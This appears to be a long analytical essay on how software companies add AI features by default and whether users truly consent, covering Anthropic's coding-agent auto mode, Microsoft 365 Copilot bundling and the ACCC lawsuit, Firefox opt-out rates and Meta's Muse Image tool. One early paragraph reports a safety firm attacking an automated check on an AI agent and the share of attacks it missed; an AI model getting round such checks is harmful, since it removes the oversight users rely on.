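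A feature that begins as opt-in can also become the default, as happened in Anthropic's coding agent. *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced the automated check as a research preview for customers on Anthropic's Team plan. In August 2026 the company announced that new sessions for individual and Team subscribers would use the mode by default from 14 August. It remained opt-in for large organisations, but Anthropic planned to change that within about a month. In October the company said the mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps the following week.

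Anthropic took some care with recorded choices. People who had already chosen another default might see one question about switching, and Anthropic's documentation says their setting stays the same if they decline. People who had never set a default received a notice and were switched to the new mode. But some of them may have left the setting alone because they liked the old default. They had no reason to record a choice they already had, so when the default changed, nothing distinguished them from people who didn't care.

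### The case for adding features gradually

Gradual release has advantages, and a company that cared only about its users would probably still work this way. The company can test a feature on a few people and correct its faults before everyone depends on it. Anthropic had the safety firm Apollo Research attack its automated check, then strengthened the check and had Apollo try again. On attacks Anthropic had not seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across all the attacks, the share missed fell from 12% to 7%.

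A single feature is also easier to withdraw than a whole redesign. Meta withdrew its Instagram function in less than a week.

Gradual release also benefits users. Someone who gets summaries in March can find out whether they are any good before she has to think about an agent. If the company released everything at once, she would face twenty unfamiliar functions on the same morning and would probably choose whichever option let her read her mail. Microsoft's September 2023 update contained more than 150 new features, and it is unlikely that anyone made a separate decision about each one.

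Kahn's remedy is also hard to apply here, because the mail company can't offer its users the full range of alternatives in the first year if it doesn't yet know what it will build in the third.

A company can release AI features one at a time and still let people make one choice that covers them all. A user can decide that she wants no generative AI in her email without knowing what each future feature will do. When the first feature arrives, the company could ask her whether she wants AI features on, off, or off until she has looked at each one. It could still test features gradually, with all the same advantages, on everyone except the users who don't want them.

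### Keeping a refusal in force

A master switch helps with all three problems in the calculations. The mail user can refuse twenty features by finding one switch instead of noticing each one as it arrives. If her chance of finding the switch is 90%, the same as her chance of noticing each feature, her chance of refusing everything rises from 12% to 90%. Refusing also takes her 5 minutes instead of 40.

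She also has only one setting to protect. If each of 20 settings independently had a 5% chance of being reset at every update, the chance of all of them surviving a year would be less than one in 200,000, compared with 54% for a single switch. The real difference would be smaller, since a faulty update would probably reset many settings together. If an update reset the master switch, everything would come back at once, but she would be more likely to notice that than the return of one icon.

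Much of the benefit depends on the switch covering future features too. Suppose it covered only those already in the program, and she used it whenever three new ones had accumulated. She would spend 30 minutes using it six times for the first 18 features, and put up with the last two. That comes to at least 34 minutes, hardly better than doing nothing. Firefox's switch does cover later features, which is probably its most valuable property.

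Being able to make exceptions matters almost as much. Suppose she would enjoy three of the twenty features, each of which would save her 15 minutes, while the other 17 would still take up 2 minutes each. If she leaves everything on, she gains 11 minutes. With a switch that only turns everything off, she loses 5 minutes. If she can turn everything off and then spend 3 minutes restoring each feature she likes, she gains 31 minutes. Firefox's switch allows this, and Enzor-DeMeo writes that users most valued having a way out.

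Farronato and colleagues provide some evidence that one general choice is better than many specific ones. Their participants spent an average of 7.34 seconds on a plain cookie banner and visited 53 different websites a week. If every site had a banner and people's time were worth $36 an hour, the banners would cost each person about $4 a week. The researchers estimated that a single browser setting would leave people $3.70 a week better off than the best site-by-site banner, mainly by saving time. In the study, 62.4% of participants said they would prefer that setting.

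The estimated gain from browser-level controls depends on the model. In a May 2026 summary, Farronato and colleagues say that these controls improve people's welfare by 150% more than a ban on manipulative designs does, but the dollar figures from October 2025 implied a much larger gap. Cookies are also an imperfect comparison for AI features. They do much the same thing on every website, whereas translation and an agent that answers mail have little in common. People therefore lose more by giving one answer to all AI features, which is another reason to allow exceptions.

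A company that doesn't want to build a master switch can at least store each refusal with the user's account. This would stop resets and repeated invitations, but it would not help her notice the next feature, and she would still need 3 minutes to refuse each one. It also protects only people who have already refused, as the change of default in Anthropic's coding agent shows. To protect the rest, a company that changes a default could leave existing users on the old setting until they choose.

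Medical research offers a third model, in which a participant's initial consent does not cover every later change to the study. American federal rules on research with human participants require researchers, where appropriate, to tell participants about significant new findings that might affect their willingness to continue. If the study changes in an important way, researchers often ask for consent again.

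For the mail program, this would mean asking the user again when a feature gains a new power over her affairs, such as sending replies instead of only suggesting them. The program would not ask about every update, because monthly requests would soon train her to click "OK". She might tolerate a yearly review of the features she has accepted in one program, but most people use dozens of programs, and a yearly review of each would mean a question every week or two.

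A company should seek fresh consent mostly from people who said yes. If it also used fresh consent to reopen every refusal, it would be treating "no" as "maybe later". A person who refused early on may miss something good, so the company could list new features on the settings page, where she can look when she is curious.

The master switch needs a rule about what counts as an AI feature, and fresh consent needs one about what counts as a new power. The company will usually write both rules. The switch could fail to turn off a function that drafts replies if the company called it "smart" instead of "AI". It would be better to define the switch by what a function does, such as writing text or acting in the user's name, so that a new label would not change what she has refused.

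## When declining AI means paying more or leaving the product

A master switch can remove AI features from the screen, but it doesn't change the price. Companies often bundle an AI feature, selling it only with a product people already want, so someone who refuses to use the feature still pays for it. When Microsoft added Copilot to its home subscriptions in Britain, it raised the price of the Personal plan from £59.99 to £84.99 a year. Turner, in *Microsoft 365 prices have risen by up to £30 a year*, warned readers of Which? that turning Copilot off would not lower the price. Subscribers had to find a different plan to avoid the increase.

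Bundling is common and often harmless. Newspaper readers who never do the crossword rarely complain that it comes with the news. A single plan is simple to sell, and it lets people discover uses for things they wouldn't have bought separately. But it also makes it hard to tell whether anybody wanted the new feature. Tsai (2025), in *Opting Out of Microsoft 365's Copilot AI*, quotes Dare Obasanjo's two explanations for why Microsoft and Google both put AI into their office suites and raised the price. Either too few people were buying the AI on its own, or the companies thought people would happily pay once they had tried it. Microsoft had a plan with Copilot and one without, so it could have found out by showing subscribers the two side by side.

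### What Microsoft told its Australian subscribers

On 31 October 2024, Microsoft announced that it was adding Copilot and an image tool called Designer to Microsoft 365 Personal and Family in Australia and five other countries. Both plans include Word, Excel, PowerPoint, email and online storage. In Australia, Personal rose from A$109 to A$159 a year, and Family, which up to six people can share, rose from A$139 to A$179. Only the owner of a Family subscription could use Copilot, the main addition. In October 2026, *Microsoft 365 Consumer Subscriptions Are Transitioning to Shared AI Benefits* (Giret, 2026) reported that Microsoft was extending the AI features to every member.

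Microsoft also had two plans, Personal Classic and Family Classic, that let subscribers keep their existing features at the old price, without Copilot. According to Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 Classic Explained*, Classic and Copilot subscribers install the same software, and the licence determines which features appear.

The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), which enforces the country's consumer law, published a timeline for an example subscriber who bought a Personal plan on 19 April 2024 and left automatic renewal on. On 9 January 2025, Microsoft emailed the subscriber to announce the AI features and a price of A$159 from the next renewal. On 13 April, it sent another email saying it would take the payment unless the subscriber cancelled two days before 19 April, which left four days to cancel. The subscriber did nothing, and the plan renewed at A$159.

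Neither email mentioned Classic, nor did Microsoft's online shop. To see it, the subscriber had to open their account settings and select "Cancel subscription", which someone who wanted to keep using Word had no reason to do. The next page offered Classic as an alternative to leaving.

The ACCC sued Microsoft and its Australian subsidiary in the Federal Court on 27 October 2025. According to the ACCC's *Concise Statement* (2025), the filing that opened the case, about 2.7 million people received the first email. The ACCC alleges that Microsoft misled them by suggesting that they had to accept Copilot and pay more to keep their subscription, and that their only other option was to cancel. It also alleges that Microsoft knew many consumers were sceptical of Copilot and hid Classic so that fewer would choose it. The court has not ruled on these allegations. The maximum penalty for each breach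 is at least A$50 million, and could be much higher if Microsoft gained a lot from the breach.

If the ACCC is right, these subscribers had an acceptable alternative but, like Colburn's bank manager, could not choose it because they did not know about it.

### The apology and the refunds

Ten days after the ACCC sued, Microsoft (2025) apologised to its Australian subscribers and conceded that it "could have been clearer" about the version without AI. Its email said they could stay on their current plan, for which "no action is needed", or switch to Classic by 31 December 2025. Microsoft would refund those who switched the difference in price, starting from their first renewal after 30 November 2024.

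This email corrected the main fault by describing both plans and giving both prices. But Microsoft kept the more expensive plan as the default, so subscribers who had never opened Copilot and overlooked the email kept paying the higher price. Microsoft had some reason not to move everyone back to Classic, since people who relied on Copilot would have lost it without warning. It could instead have asked each subscriber to pick a plan at the next renewal.

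iTnews' *Microsoft in damage control over Copilot bundling bungle* gave a reported figure of up to A$175 million for the refunds. That is about A$65 for each of the 2.7 million subscribers, or what 13 months of the monthly Personal plan would have cost them in extra charges. Many people paid less extra than that, and many presumably didn't switch, so the real total is probably far lower.

*Microsoft's Refund Glitch Deepens Customer Trust Challenge Amid Australian Legal Action* (Willing, 2025) reported problems on the first day of refunds, and Office Watch noted that Microsoft had confirmed some of the links in its emails didn't work. On Microsoft's support forum, Pallari (2025), in *Is the email I received genuine from Microsoft*, asked whether the link was safe to click and why a plan that had always cost A$139 now cost A$179. Pallari is one person out of millions, but apparently still didn't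 know what the extra A$40 was for a year after the announcement.

### Is change what subscribers sign up for?

Microsoft has since filed a defence. The Australian law firm Maddocks sets out the arguments in *Necessary Innovation or Hidden Choices?* (2026) and expects the main ones to face difficulty. Microsoft does not dispute the price rises or the wording of its emails. It accepts that it did not mention Classic in the emails or the October announcement, but denies that it had to.

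Its broadest argument is that the essence of subscription software is "delivering the latest innovations to subscribers as they become available". On this view, Copilot is a name for a changing set of AI features, and adding it was one more change to a product that everyone knew would change, so subscribers had in effect accepted it in advance.

Much of this is true. People who want the same version of Word for years can buy it outright, while subscribers pay partly to receive new versions and don't expect Microsoft to ask permission for each one. Microsoft also points out that, apart from currency adjustments, it had not raised the Australian prices of these plans since launching them in about 2013 and 2014.

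But people who expect a product to change have not agreed to every change at every price. Subscribers can decide at each monthly or yearly renewal whether to continue, but they can't decide well if they don't know what the company is offering. Maddocks similarly objects that the argument helps explain why Microsoft added Copilot but does not address the complaint that Microsoft left Classic out of its emails.

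The argument that subscribing means accepting whatever comes next would also excuse changes that aren't innovations. In October 2026, Microsoft cut the storage in new Family subscriptions from 6 terabytes to 2 without lowering the price, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft 365 just plummeted in value again*. Microsoft presents the new shared storage as more flexible. Existing subscribers will generally lose the space at their first renewal on or after 2 May 2027. It is hard to believe that they accepted the cut when they subscribed.

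Copilot was also fairly easy to separate from the rest. Microsoft had been selling it to home users as an extra subscription, Copilot Pro, since January 2024. Its October announcement attributed the price rise to the value added "over the past decade", including security software and a video editor. Classic included those too and still cost A$109, so the extra A$50 seems to have paid for Copilot, Designer and later additions, unless Classic was a special discount.

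### Was Classic a retention offer?

Microsoft says that Classic was a retention offer, a deal for customers who are about to leave. It describes Classic as a temporary plan that would not get later AI updates and would eventually be discontinued. Companies routinely make such offers without mentioning them in every letter. If a phone company had to advertise its best discount to everyone, it would probably stop offering it.

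However, a retention offer usually gives people a better deal than the one they have, whereas Classic let subscribers keep the same programs at the price they were already paying. When a company writes to people about a change, they can reasonably expect it to tell them whether they can avoid it.

Putting the offer behind the "Cancel" button was also unfair to the people who depended most on Word. They were much less likely to press the button than people who were ready to give up Word, so they were more likely to miss the cheaper plan and pay for AI they didn't want.

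The defence is also hard to reconcile with the apology. In November 2025 Microsoft regretted not announcing Classic to more subscribers, "not just to those who opted to cancel". It now argues that the cancellation page was the proper place for the offer.

### Did later posts disclose it?

Microsoft also argues that it did tell people. Its first email linked to instructions for managing a subscription, "including how to cancel", and its second also mentioned managing the subscription. In a post on 16 January 2025, Microsoft (2025) wrote that existing subscribers could move to Classic "for a limited time". A Microsoft support article gives the steps, which include "Cancel subscription".

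Subscribers can't learn from a link about cancelling that they could stay and pay less. The post mentioned this option near the end, but it came too late for people who had renewed in December 2024 and already paid the higher price. It also appeared a week after the example subscriber's first email, so that person would have had to look for news about a decision Microsoft had just described to them. Microsoft sent the second email almost three months after the post, when it had already announced Classic publicly and could have mentioned it in one sentence.

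Microsoft also says in its defence that its Australian company only resold the subscriptions. That may affect who is responsible and has to pay, but not whether subscribers had a fair choice.

Even if the ACCC wins on every point, Australians will not gain a right to software without AI, because the case depends on Classic having existed. If Microsoft had abolished the old plan, it could truthfully have told subscribers to accept Copilot at the new price or cancel. Subscribers would have been better informed than they were, but they could not have kept the old plan.

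### A cheaper plan that is hard to find

Microsoft has not promised to keep Classic. Turner reported in July 2025 that the company might phase it out in mid-2026, and that anyone who cancelled their subscription would be unable to return to it. New customers can't buy it, and people who subscribed through Apple, Google or another seller may not be able to switch. Office Watch says that in April 2026 Microsoft described Classic as an option for "some existing Family subscribers", usually offered during cancellation. Classic subscribers must leave automatic renewal on, and Office Watch mentions reports that Microsoft moved some of them to a more expensive plan anyway.

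In *Request for 365 personal classic*, a subscriber whom Microsoft had charged £84.99 instead of £59.99 asked for the Classic plan, which has no AI. An adviser on Microsoft's forum replied in January 2026 that the company had discontinued it. Tsai had tried to switch to Classic in January 2025, but after more than an hour of online chat, Microsoft's support said to wait until the subscription was due for renewal. In November 2026, when it was due, Tsai cancelled, signed up again and tried to cancel again, but never saw Classic as an option. Microsoft offered two free months of the plan with AI. One of Tsai's readers got Classic by turning off recurring billing.

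We can't tell from these accounts how many people Microsoft turned away, and the offer may vary by country and type of plan. But subscribers can hardly plan around an option that may or may not appear after they start to cancel. The price also depended on more than AI. Turner found that British employees whose workplace belonged to a discount scheme could get the Personal plan, with Copilot, for £59.49 a year, 50p less than Classic.

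### The Italian and British investigations

On 26 June 2026, the Italian Competition Authority (2026) announced an investigation into the same price rise. It is concerned that Microsoft gave people information in fragments and did not make it clear enough that it had added Copilot and Designer. It also notes that Microsoft seems to have put consumers on the more expensive plan unless they withdrew. It considers that Microsoft's communication may have been an aggressive practice as well as an uninformative one, because it appears to have unduly restricted people's freedom of choice. The Australian case concerns only whether Microsoft misled people.

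Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) followed on 27 July. According to the CMA's *Microsoft* (2026), officials are examining whether subscribers received key information about the plans, including the difference in cost, before they renewed. Slaughter and May, a law firm, puts that difference at about £25 a year and notes that the CMA can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. Neither authority has made a finding, and the CMA expects to give an update by the end of 2026.

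### Products with no version without AI

Subscribers who found the Classic plan could refuse Copilot and keep Word, but many products have neither such a plan nor a complete off switch. Meta put its assistant into WhatsApp without a setting to remove it. People can avoid Google's AI Overviews one search at a time but, as Knutsson found, cannot turn them off permanently.

People can leave Google Search more easily than WhatsApp. Someone who dislikes AI Overviews can change search engine in about a minute without losing files or contacts, though they may like the new results less. Installing another messaging app is just as quick, but the app is useless until other people install it too. A parent who relies on a WhatsApp group of thirty other parents can't move the group alone. Even if all thirty would prefer another app, they may stay because each is waiting for the others to switch.

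However, AI Overviews are more intrusive than a chatbot button in a messaging app, because they appear unasked, while the button usually does nothing until someone presses it. A missing off switch matters most when a feature acts unasked in a product that people can't easily leave. The invented mail company's agent would be an example if users couldn't turn it off.

### When an employer decides

At work, people may have no plan to choose and no setting to change. Their organisation buys the software and an administrator controls it.

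Employers have good reasons to decide which AI features their staff can use. They own the accounts, are responsible for confidential files, and need colleagues to use compatible tools. They also usually choose other work tools, such as the phone system. An administrator can refuse a feature for thousands of people at once, including those who would never have found the setting to turn it off. A law firm, for example, might block email summaries until it knows where the feature sends its clients' emails. But blocking a feature can also frustrate an employee who would benefit from it, such as someone with dyslexia who wants help with drafting.

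But an employer's permission is not the employees' consent. If an employee can avoid a feature only by resigning from a job she can't afford to lose, resigning could be an unacceptable alternative even by Olsaretti's strict standard.

It would be reasonable to let the employer decide what software does with the organisation's documents, and to ask the employee about what it does in her name. The employer could turn on summaries of project emails for everyone. But an agent that writes to clients under her signature would need her agreement, because her reputation is at stake as well as the firm's. Asking isn't enough if she fears her manager's reaction, so she must also be able to refuse without harming her position.

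### When "you can leave" is a fair answer

A company can respond to these complaints by saying that customers are free to leave. The strength of that response depends on lock-in, which is everything a person would lose or have to redo by leaving. The ACCC's chair, Gina Cass-Gottlieb, called the Office programs "essential in many people's lives" and said the bundle had few substitutes.

A calculation with made-up numbers shows the effect of lock-in. Suppose an Australian subscriber would have been equally happy with Word at its old price or a free rival, and the price rise makes the rival better by A$50 a year. Moving her files and learning the new program would take ten hours, and she values her time at A$30 an hour, so leaving would cost her A$300, which would take six years to recover. If she expects to need the program for only five years, she is better off staying and paying for an assistant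 she never opens. She renews because leaving would cost her more, so her renewal doesn't show that Copilot is worth A$50 a year to her.

Microsoft's own alternatives have similar drawbacks. Office 2024 is a one-time purchase for a single computer, without the cloud storage or upgrades to later versions. The Basic plan costs £19.99 a year in Britain and includes 100 gigabytes of storage, about a tenth of the Personal plan's allowance, so anyone who has stored more would have to move the excess before switching. Lock-in also tends to grow, because each year users add files and work with more colleagues and clients who expect documents in the usual format. Dayvyd found this with designers who use Adobe's software.

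Telling people they can leave is fairer when they have little to lose by leaving. Someone choosing an office program for the first time can compare Microsoft's plan with its rivals before putting any files in it. An existing user can leave more easily if the company gives several months' notice and lets her export her work in a format other programs can open. The extent of her objection also matters, since one unwanted button is rarely a good enough reason to ask a company for a separate version.

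It also matters how hard it would be for the company to keep offering a version without AI. A two-person firm that rebuilds its note-taking app around AI may be unable to maintain the old version, and it can fairly tell users to switch to another app. Microsoft has a weaker excuse, because the same software already runs with or without Copilot, depending on the licence. It would still have to support both plans, which would differ more as it added features. But it could show both prices in the renewal email at almost no cost beyond the lost revenue from people who would have chosen Classic.

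## What low opt-out rates show about what people want

A company that turns on an AI feature for everybody can point out in its defense that people are free to turn it off and hardly any do. This argument is worth taking seriously because changing a setting takes some effort, so someone who does it probably means it, whereas complaining on social media is easy. If people disliked a feature as much as its critics say, we would expect more of them to turn it off.

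### Firefox's 1%

The best-known opt-out figures come from Firefox. Enzor-DeMeo reported in August 2026 that in the months after Mozilla released its master switch, about 1% of users turned AI off completely and 3% turned off particular features. The Next Web's *Firefox’s AI kill switch exists. Only 1% of users have flipped it* puts the browser's audience at around 200 million people a month, so the two groups would be roughly 2 million and 6 million.

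Obstacles are unlikely to explain numbers this low. The switch is a single, lasting setting that several news outlets covered. Most Firefox users had to install the browser themselves, so they should be more willing than other people to change a setting, and some had loudly demanded this one. If only 1% of them used it, the share could be even lower in a product with a hidden switch and less opinionated users.

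The Next Web concluded that people wanted the option but did not want to use it, which is not odd. The Independent's *Hate talking to AI customer support?* (2026) describes a Johns Hopkins University survey in which 73% of 2,122 American adults wanted a legal right to deal with a real person in medicine, courts, schools and benefits offices. Even the respondents most positive about AI wanted this right.

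Enzor-DeMeo is more cautious, saying it would be a mistake to read the figures as people loving AI. Most users found value in translation, and they were more likely to turn off features that felt closer to generative AI.

The figures are also hard to interpret because most of Firefox's AI features do nothing until somebody clicks them. A user who dislikes AI and never clicks has already declined it in the way that matters most to her, and changing the settings would only remove buttons from her toolbar. So the other 96% must include people who use the features every day, people who ignore them and people who don't know they exist, and the opt-out figures can't separate these groups. A 1% opt-out rate for Gmail's summaries, which appear without a click, would be better evidence of acceptance if people knew how to turn them off.

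### What people say when someone asks them

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults in February 2026, with a margin of error of 1.6 percentage points (Pew Research Center, 2026). Most respondents (63%) thought AI was advancing too quickly, while 2% thought it was advancing too slowly, and 71% expected it to make their personal information less secure. Yet 49% used chatbots, up from 33% in 2024 (when the question was slightly different), and 60% read the AI summaries above search results. Adults under 30 were especially likely to use AI and were also the most pessimistic about its effect on society.

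People evidently use things they disapprove of, so a company can't infer approval from use. Its critics can't infer much from the disapproval either, because someone who worries about AI in general may still like having her email summarised. The survey did not ask about features that an update had turned on. Its closest question was about search summaries, and 10% of people were not sure whether they had ever read one, so they can hardly have decided whether to use them.

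Other surveys included more direct questions about refusing AI. Circana's *Most Consumers Are Aware of AI, but One-Third Don’t Want It* (2026) reported that 86% of American consumers knew about AI in phones and other devices and that 35% were not interested in having it. EMARKETER's *AI assistants face consumer skepticism, value concerns* cites a YouGov survey in which 31% of American adults said they would drop a product if they couldn't turn off its AI assistant.

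These figures are far above Firefox's 1%, surely in part because many people who tell a pollster they would abandon a product would keep using it. But the YouGov question was about products with no off switch. Someone could answer it sincerely, then find the switch in Firefox, feel reassured and not use it.

The most lopsided result comes from DuckDuckGo, a search engine that attracts people who care about privacy. In January 2026 it invited the public to vote for or against AI, and 90% of more than 175,000 votes were against, as TechSpot reported. The vote is weak evidence of what the public wants, because anyone on the web could take part and the company could not tell its own users from other visitors. The founder, Weinberg, also opened the vote in *Yes AI or No AI, that is the question* by asking "Did anyone give you a choice?", a leading question that favors a vote against AI.

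Cyber Daily's *DuckDuckGo asks, and the people answer* (2026) reported an even more one-sided early count, with 93% of 61,487 votes against, so about 88% of the later votes were against. The strongest opponents seem to have voted first, as one would expect, since the company announced the vote on Reddit.

DuckDuckGo's poll counted only people who cared enough to vote. An opt-out rate has the opposite fault, because it counts people as a yes even if they never considered the question. DuckDuckGo also set up two addresses for its search engine, one with the AI features and one without. If it showed both addresses to a random sample of its users, the share who kept using each would be more informative than the poll.

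### Separating what people want from the default

In *Revealed-Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, Goldin and Reck (2020) worked out what we can learn about people's preferences when their choices depend on the default. Their method needs data from both defaults. Suppose the hypothetical mail company randomly splits its users into two groups, with summaries off by default in one and on by default in the other. Let A be the share of users who have summaries when the default is off, and B the share who have them when the default is on.

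Anyone who turns summaries on when they started off has gone against the default, so she presumably wants them. Anyone who turns them off when they started on presumably doesn't. If the two groups are alike, A is the share of all users who would have summaries whatever the default, and 1 − B is the share who would refuse them whatever the default. Everybody else ends up with whatever the company picked. Among the people whose choice does not follow the default, the share who want summaries is therefore:

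A / (A + 1 − B)

Goldin and Reck give the example of a company that wants to use its customers' data for advertising. If the customers have to opt in, 40% give permission. If they have to opt out, 65% give permission and the other 35% refuse. Taken alone, the two permission rates would lead us to opposite conclusions about what most customers want. The formula gives 40 / (40 + 35), or 53%, so the customers with a settled choice are almost evenly divided.

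Now suppose that only 1% of people turn a feature off when it starts on, as with Firefox's master switch. The results depend almost entirely on A:

| Share who turn the feature on when it starts off (A) | Share who want it, among people whose choice does not follow the default | Share of all users whose choice does not follow the default |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 33% | 1.5% |
| 1% | 50% | 2% |
| 10% | 91% | 11% |
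| 40% | 98% | 41% |

The opt-out rate is the same in every row, so we can't tell from it alone whether most of these people want the feature or reject it. Enzor-DeMeo gives no figure for A. Mozilla could get one by releasing a version of Firefox with the AI features blocked to a small random group and counting how many people unblocked them.

The result is also sensitive to small changes in the opt-out rate. If every Firefox user who turned off particular features had turned off the same one, that feature's opt-out rate would be 4%. With A at 10%, the formula would give 71% instead of 91%, and with A at 0.5% it would give 11% instead of 33%.

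### What the formula takes for granted

One of Goldin and Reck's four assumptions is that the default does not change what a person wants. This assumption would fail if receiving summaries for a month made people want them.

The two groups must also be alike, which is why the company should assign people at random. Gmail's smart features start on in the United States and off in Europe, but comparing users in the two places could be misleading. Americans and Europeans may want different things from their email, and the formula would count that difference as part of the default's effect.

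The formula assumes that people who would make the same choice under either default prefer what they choose. Suppose a user would decline summaries under either default because she wrongly believes that the company trains its models on her mail. The formula counts her as someone who doesn't want summaries, although she might want them if she knew that it doesn't.

Finally, the default must not push anyone to choose the opposite. Some people might turn on a feature they found themselves but turn it off if an update imposed it, as the complaints about Firefox suggest. They would count as wanting the feature in the group where it is off by default and as refusing it in the group where it is on by default, which pulls the result towards 50%. A result of 91% would therefore mean that the true figure is at least 91%, and a result of 33% would mean that it is at most 33%.

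Even if all four assumptions hold, the formula leaves out the people who follow the default. Goldin and Reck can show only that the share of all users who want the feature lies between A and B. In the first row of the table, that range is 0.5% to 99%. The stronger the default effect, the less a company can learn from its opt-out rate, because more of the people it counts as satisfied would also have accepted the opposite setting.

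Researchers can say more about these people only by making assumptions about them. In a 2018 version of the paper, Goldin and Reck did this for the pension plan that Madrian and Shea studied, where 49% of employees joined under opt-in and 86% under opt-out. Among the 63% of employees whose decision did not depend on the default, the formula gives 78% in favour of joining. Goldin and Reck then estimated what the other 37% wanted. If those employees had the same preferences as colleagues of the same age, sex, race and pay who chose regardless of the default, 71% of them wanted to join. If they followed the default because the decision made little difference to them, the estimate falls to 56%.

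Either way, automatic enrolment probably gave most of the passive employees what they wanted, which is good evidence that a default can serve people who never think about it. But a mail company can't assume the same of its own defaults, because the plan came with a generous employer contribution and nearly half of the employees had joined when they had to sign up themselves.

Goldin and Reck also suggest learning about the people who follow the default by making the decision easier for some of them and seeing what they do. In their hypothetical figures for the advertising example, an easier choice raises permission under opt-in from 40% to 45% and lowers it under opt-out from 65% to 50%. An extra 20% of customers now decide for themselves, 5% in favour and 15% against, so only a quarter of these customers want to give permission. The mail company could do the same by putting the switch for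 summaries in the banner for half of each group. If most of the people who then decided for themselves chose to have no summaries, the low opt-out rate would have understated how many people didn't want them.

### The case for letting people try a feature

The best argument for default-on features is that people cannot want a function they have never come across, and an opt-in setting mostly reaches people who explore their settings. This argument does not depend on the opt-out rate. Suppose that summaries would save 40 out of every 100 users an hour a year, but only 5 of those 40 would find the feature if it started off. Opt-in would save the group 5 hours a year. Default-on would save 40 hours, or 30 if each of the other 60 users lost ten minutes a year scrolling past summaries.

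The answer changes if only 10 of the 100 users would benefit. Opt-in would still save 5 hours. Turning the feature on by default would save those 10 users 10 hours in total, but the other 90 would lose 15. So a company needs to know how many people the feature helps, and how much, before it can use this argument. It can't learn that from a low opt-out rate, because most people would put up with ten wasted minutes a year whether the feature helped many users or few.

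Some evidence from AI users is encouraging. In the survey by Gottfried and colleagues, 49% of adults used chatbots. Of all adults, 30% said that chatbots helped their productivity and 5% said that chatbots hurt it, which is about six in ten users and one in ten users. Answers about creativity were more mixed, with about a fifth of users saying that chatbots hurt theirs, even though they still used them. Most chatbot users in the survey had presumably tried one because they expected it to be useful, so we can't assume that people who get an AI feature through an update would be as pleased.

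The search-engine experiment by Allcott and colleagues is more relevant, because most participants would not otherwise have tried Bing. A third of the Google users who accepted payment to use Bing for two weeks chose to keep it, and the rest went back to Google. Using Bing evidently corrected some people's low expectations of it and confirmed other people's.

PC Gamer argues that the Circana survey contradicts companies' occasional suggestion that people turn down AI because they don't understand it. Among people who did not want AI on their devices, nearly two thirds said their devices worked fine as they were, 59% were worried about privacy, 43% did not want to pay more, and only 15% said the technology seemed too complicated. This doesn't settle the matter, since someone can think her phone works fine because she hasn't seen what else it could do, and a trial might change her mind. A trial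 is much less likely to persuade people who object over privacy, and for them, starting one without asking is part of the problem.

People can also find AI without having it put in front of them. ChatGPT, which most of its users had to seek out, was by far the most popular chatbot in the Pew survey, used by 44% of adults. Copilot was used by 17% and Meta's assistant by 14%, although Microsoft and Meta had put them in some of the most widely used software in the world. ChatGPT had a head start, and some people may use a built-in assistant without knowing its name. Still, many people seem to have had access to Copilot or Meta's assistant for a long time without using or removing it, which looks more like indifference than approval.

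The argument from discovery is strongest for small functions that people wouldn't otherwise hear about. Few people look for a browser that can translate pages, but many are glad to have one when they need to read a train timetable in Portuguese. A company can introduce such a function by offering it when it would help, or by turning it on for a month and then asking people whether to keep it.

### Muse Image and the value of protest

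An early opt-out rate is a poor measure of what people want, because they first have to hear about a feature and find its setting. A company can remove the feature before many people have done so. Meta's *Introducing Muse Image* (2026) went online on 7 July, and the tool let people tag a public Instagram account and use its photos as a reference for new images. On 10 July, less than 77 hours later, Meta announced that it had removed this function. The rest of the image generator stayed.

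Kanchwala's (2026) *Instagram Users Raise Privacy Concerns Over Meta's AI Image Tool* reported that Meta left out private accounts and users under 18, and that a spokesperson described the opt-out controls for everyone else as easy to use. But MacRumors' *Stop Others Using Your Instagram Photos in AI Prompts* pointed out that account holders were not notified when somebody used their photos, and that opting out did not delete images already made. Several users also said online that the setting had turned back on after they turned it off. If so, Meta's count of refusals would have been too low.

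Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 5% of account holders heard about the feature in those three days and 60% of them opted out. Meta could truthfully have reported that 97% of people had left it on, even though most of those who knew about it had turned it off.

Protest reached Meta much faster. Veiga describes a flurry of posts telling Instagram users how to opt out, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA urged its members to change their settings. Stan (2026), in *Meta pulls Muse Image AI after Hollywood privacy backlash*, also names the talent agency CAA and actors including Hannah Einbinder among the critics. Protesters can also explain their objections, which an opt-out rate does not record. Thorin Klosowski of the EFF argued that the function should have been opt-in because it used photos people had been posting for years in a new way that they had not had in mind when they joined.

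Protesters are no more representative than the people who voted in DuckDuckGo's poll. Actors earn their living partly from their faces, and they have a union and agents to speak for them. The protest over AI in Firefox was also loud, but few people used the off switch when it came. Perhaps few Instagram users would have opted out even after a year.

But the share of users who object matters less for Muse Image than for Firefox. A Firefox user who never blocks AI has a few buttons she doesn't need, while an Instagram user who never hears about the setting may find that a stranger has put her face in a picture. That most other people didn't mind doesn't justify doing this to her. Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026) presents the dispute as a choice between letting people opt out and getting their agreement first. Getting agreement first is clearly the better rule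 for a use like this.

The argument that people may come to like what they try does not help Meta much here either, because the person trying the tool is the one making the image. The account holder is a third party who could be in dozens of pictures without ever having tried it.

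## What the law requires before a feature is added or switched on

In the European Union, Britain and the United States, no general law makes a company ask people before it adds an AI feature to software they already use. The company may have to ask if it also does something else, such as using personal data in a new way or raising the price. The EU's AI Act mostly regulates high-risk uses and makes companies disclose when people are dealing with an AI system, so it adds little to these requirements.

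### Personal data

Data protection law comes closest to imposing a duty to ask. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which Britain has largely kept, defines consent as freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and requires a statement or a clear affirmative action. A person must also be able to withdraw consent as easily as she gave it. Silence never counts as consent under the GDPR, however well a change is announced, whereas Simmons thought it could bind the members of a board if the chairman asked them properly.

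The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), applied this standard to defaults in *Planet49* (2019). Planet49 ran an online lottery in Germany, and people who entered saw two boxes. The first was empty, and they had to tick it to take part, which allowed sponsors to contact them. The second was already ticked and allowed cookies that tracked them for advertising, but they could untick it and still enter. The court held that a pre-ticked box does not give valid consent, because nobody can tell whether a person who left it ticked agreed to the tracking or failed to notice the box. It also held that the company must tell people how long the cookies last and whether third parties can access them.

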